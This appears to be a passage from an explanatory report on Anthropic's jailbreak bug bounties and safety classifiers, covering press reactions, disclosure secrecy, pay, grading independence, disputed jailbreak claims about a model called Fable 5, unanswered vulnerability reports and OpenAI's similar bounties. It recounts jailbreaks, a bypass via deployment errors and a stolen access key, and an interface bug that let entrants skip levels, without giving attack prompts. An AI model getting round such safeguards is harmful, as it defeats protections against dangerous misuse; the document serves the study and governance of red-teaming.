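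During those eleven months, Anthropic was offering up to $35,000 for beating its classifiers while tens of thousands of contractors could use its models without them. Bounty participants could not have discovered this, because they attacked a version with the filters on. Mowshowitz writes that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance the person had gone around them. The one apparent universal jailbreak of 2024 fits that description, since it depended on a deployment error.

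A smaller breach on the same platforms exposed a more capable model. The Next Web reported that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which for about two weeks gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes. Anthropic has since written in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than intended.

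## What did outsiders make of it, and do their criticisms hold?

Press coverage in August 2024 mostly relayed the announcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"* was a typical short summary of the target, the domains and the reward. Techopedia also asked whether bug bounties could help AI companies with jailbreaks, but there were no results yet to argue about. Fuller comment came on 3 February 2025, when Anthropic publicised the outcome of the bounty and opened its public challenge.

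### Reactions in February 2025

Alex Robey, a researcher who had built SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, was impressed by the bounty and the automated tests. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, he called evaluations on this scale rare and said Anthropic had "clearly demonstrated robustness" against attacks that work on most other commercial models. He still thought developers should put several overlapping defences around a model.

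The same article reported that nobody got Claude to answer more than five of the ten questions. That is true only of fully detailed answers, since in nine reports at least seven answers met the pass mark.

Some coverage also failed to distinguish between the two versions of the classifiers. VentureBeat gave the improved version's low refusal rate and then described the bounty as a further test, without mentioning that participants had attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic. A reader could easily conclude that one system had achieved both results. The Decoder (2025) distinguished the versions, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* mentioned both the "impractically high refusal rates" and the possibility of grading errors.

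Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic defined success as a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial successes, and Sharma and colleagues reported them, so his objection applies more to the headline result than to the program itself.

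Most comment on the public challenge was about who had passed which level. VentureBeat reported that a bug in the interface let some entrants, including a prolific jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, advance without jailbreaking the model. The fault was in the software around the classifiers, as with the deployment error in 2024. The Decoder later reported that one entrant had passed all eight levels within six days, though Jan Leike of Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's final review of the winning entries made that statement out of date.

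### Secrecy

Anthropic chose who could take part in the 2024 bounty and did not publish the attacks. The most detailed criticism of such terms is *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release.

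They quote a rule in Anthropic's CBRN program against disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". That was the wording in August 2026, but the 2024 participants may have agreed to different terms.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, since criminals could use a jailbreak published before the developer has fixed it. But they object that the secrecy rule has no end date. In conventional software security, a researcher typically keeps quiet for a few months while the company repairs the flaw, then publishes. They also find it unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

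Even resolved jailbreaks need careful handling, because a method that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model. But that is a reason to tell the other company, which the rule appears to forbid without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic's reason for using invitations, that it wanted to respond quickly to submissions, explains why it limited the number of participants but not why they had to keep quiet afterwards.

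Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would cover harmful answers and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time.

Anthropic already accepts something similar for cybersecurity. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other developers and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, and the timing fits, since Anthropic opened this channel after the US government had forced the model offline. Another possible reason is that companies can patch a software flaw, whereas instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous. That would justify withholding the answers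 indefinitely, but not withholding the fact that someone had found and reported a jailbreak.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's judgement that many of the high-scoring answers in 2024 were of little use.

### Pay

Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, which is low for skilled security work. The 90% interval for the hours gives a range of $13 to $29 an hour.

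However, participants were volunteers who chose their own hours and knew that payment depended on results. The average is a poor guide to what any one of them earned. An active participant who won the full $15,000 in 26 hours, the average time for active participants, would have made about $580 an hour, while someone whose attacks all failed might have earned nothing.

Low expected earnings matter more for the evidence than for fairness, because the best jailbreakers may have stayed away if they thought the money was poor or the chance of winning small. A null result would then be less reassuring. Non-disclosure terms can also put people off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement to tell an organisation about its faults when it might not pay them.

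According to outside critics, Anthropic itself has written that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell one on the black market. By that reasoning, a $15,000 reward should be compared with what a criminal would pay for a working universal jailbreak. Anthropic later raised its top reward, but its open program for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing.

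### Independence

Anthropic wrote the questions, set the pass mark, made the final grading decisions and published the results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers who grade their own safeguards have an incentive to understate a jailbreak's severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack. The two want developers to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Company leaders would have to approve overruling the expert, and the company's published statistics would include every such case.

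Sharma and colleagues published part of this, including the number of questions and the half-detail threshold. They had good reason to keep the questions and expected phrases secret, because of the subject and because participants were already gaming the rubric. An appeal would still be possible, since an independent expert could examine the secret material under a confidentiality agreement.

The best reply to the charge is that outside bodies, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, have also tested Anthropic's safeguards, and that outside experts found universal jailbreaks the bounty had missed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the institute published a stronger method of finding jailbreaks in February 2026, a month after Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks in its production version.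 It also reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours that April.

Accounts of outside testing differ in what they report. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities and safeguards to restrict them. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that outside and internal teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. CNAS, citing Anthropic's own model card, reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and, within days, extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

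Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and the institute's method may have been narrower. But they leave very different impressions, and Anthropic chose which one to use in its public defence. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the findings are and decide for themselves when, or whether, to act.

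### The Fable 5 claims

Two separate claims about Fable 5 circulated in June 2026. One came from Pliny, who announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch. The security writer Bruce Schneier treated the claim as fact in a two-sentence post, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

Anthropic replied that Pliny's approach was not a true jailbreak because it did not bypass the separate classifiers guarding high-risk subjects, according to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, which summarises a SecurityWeek report. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes the public evidence as disputed.

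The 2024 tests showed a real difference between the model and its classifiers. If Anthropic is right, Pliny got past the weaker layer. An independent expert could help settle this by checking whether the answers contained anything the classifiers should have blocked.

The other claim had much larger consequences. CNAS says US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. On 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

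Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the demonstration it reviewed had identified a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also showed the government's report to Moussouris, who said the company was not paying her. She concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work and behaved as intended (Willison, 2026). Willison agreed, calling the situation "such a mess".

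Moussouris's criticism of restrictive bounties makes her a credible witness, though Anthropic chose to consult her. Officials described their source as a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS considered the severity still contested in late June. Quartz (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls around the start of July. Amazon then joined Microsoft, Google and others in working with Anthropic on its scale for rating jailbreaks.

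Neither claim established a universal jailbreak, so neither contradicts the results of Anthropic's CBRN bounties. The government's reaction does strengthen Willison's objection from 2025, because a finding too narrow for the 2024 bounty's top reward was enough to take a major product offline. It also shows that officials and developers had no agreed way to judge a partial jailbreak. CNAS proposes that US agencies reproduce reported jailbreaks and rate them on four points:

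- how many kinds of request they work on
- whether they work in a single exchange, a conversation or a long agentic task
- how dangerous the results are
- how many people could obtain or repeat them

### Unanswered reports

A bounty is useful only if the company acts on what people report. The most recent complaint about this appears in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article of 5 December that cites the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. A security researcher had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He says he reported both to Anthropic, which marked them as "resolved" but did not answer his reports. A few days before the company's IPO, he tried one of them again, which he calls Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked.

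An earlier public record, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025), supports part of this story because it includes a jailbreak with the same name. The center, at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned. It had notified Anthropic on 6 March and received no statement by late April. Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X had not sent statements either, and the record listed a reply only from DeepSeek.

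The center rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but warned that the danger was greater because one method worked on so many services. If the researcher's account is accurate, Anthropic closed a report without fixing the problem, or the fix later stopped working. Either would be a failure of follow-up, which a bounty's results do not measure.

Anthropic is not unusual in this respect. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. They infer this motive from legal scholarship and lobbying over liability, without direct evidence that it explains any particular case of silence.

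Researchers also face legal risks, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Many security programs promise not to punish people who test in good faith (a "safe harbour"), but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not cover jailbreaks if the program excludes them.

They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company and set a deadline after which the researcher may publish. Participating developers would fund the rewards. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released an early version of part of this system, a tool called FLARE-AI, in July 2026. It sends reports about AI systems into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process.

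Under that process, the center notified the companies about Inception and published the problem, but it could not make them reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that FLARE-AI also depends on developers choosing to engage. A clearinghouse would still let the public see when a developer had not responded, which a private bounty does not.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI has since used the same format, a fixed set of questions with a large reward for one method that gets them all answered. In July 2025, its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks, to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions with one prompt. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. Participants needed an invitation and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their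 prompts, the model's answers and all communications.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with the same rewards and nearly the same terms. It also required that the winning prompt not trigger OpenAI's moderation system.

These terms resemble those of Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, including the larger prize for a universal jailbreak, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI copied them. OpenAI's task was stricter in one respect because it required a single prompt, whereas Anthropic let participants adapt a general strategy to each question. OpenAI was also testing products already in use, so a successful attack would have exposed a weakness that others could exploit immediately.

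OpenAI has since run a similar bounty for GPT-5.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were largely critical, objecting that the nondisclosure agreement silenced participants and gave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. One commenter was interested in the subject but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few forum comments are not enough to tell how many capable people stayed away.

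OpenAI (2026) still leaves jailbreaks out of its permanent safety bounty, but invites researchers to apply to private campaigns as they arise. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they have, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google's reason is that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and OpenAI gave a similar explanation in 2023. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, pointing to defences that can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.
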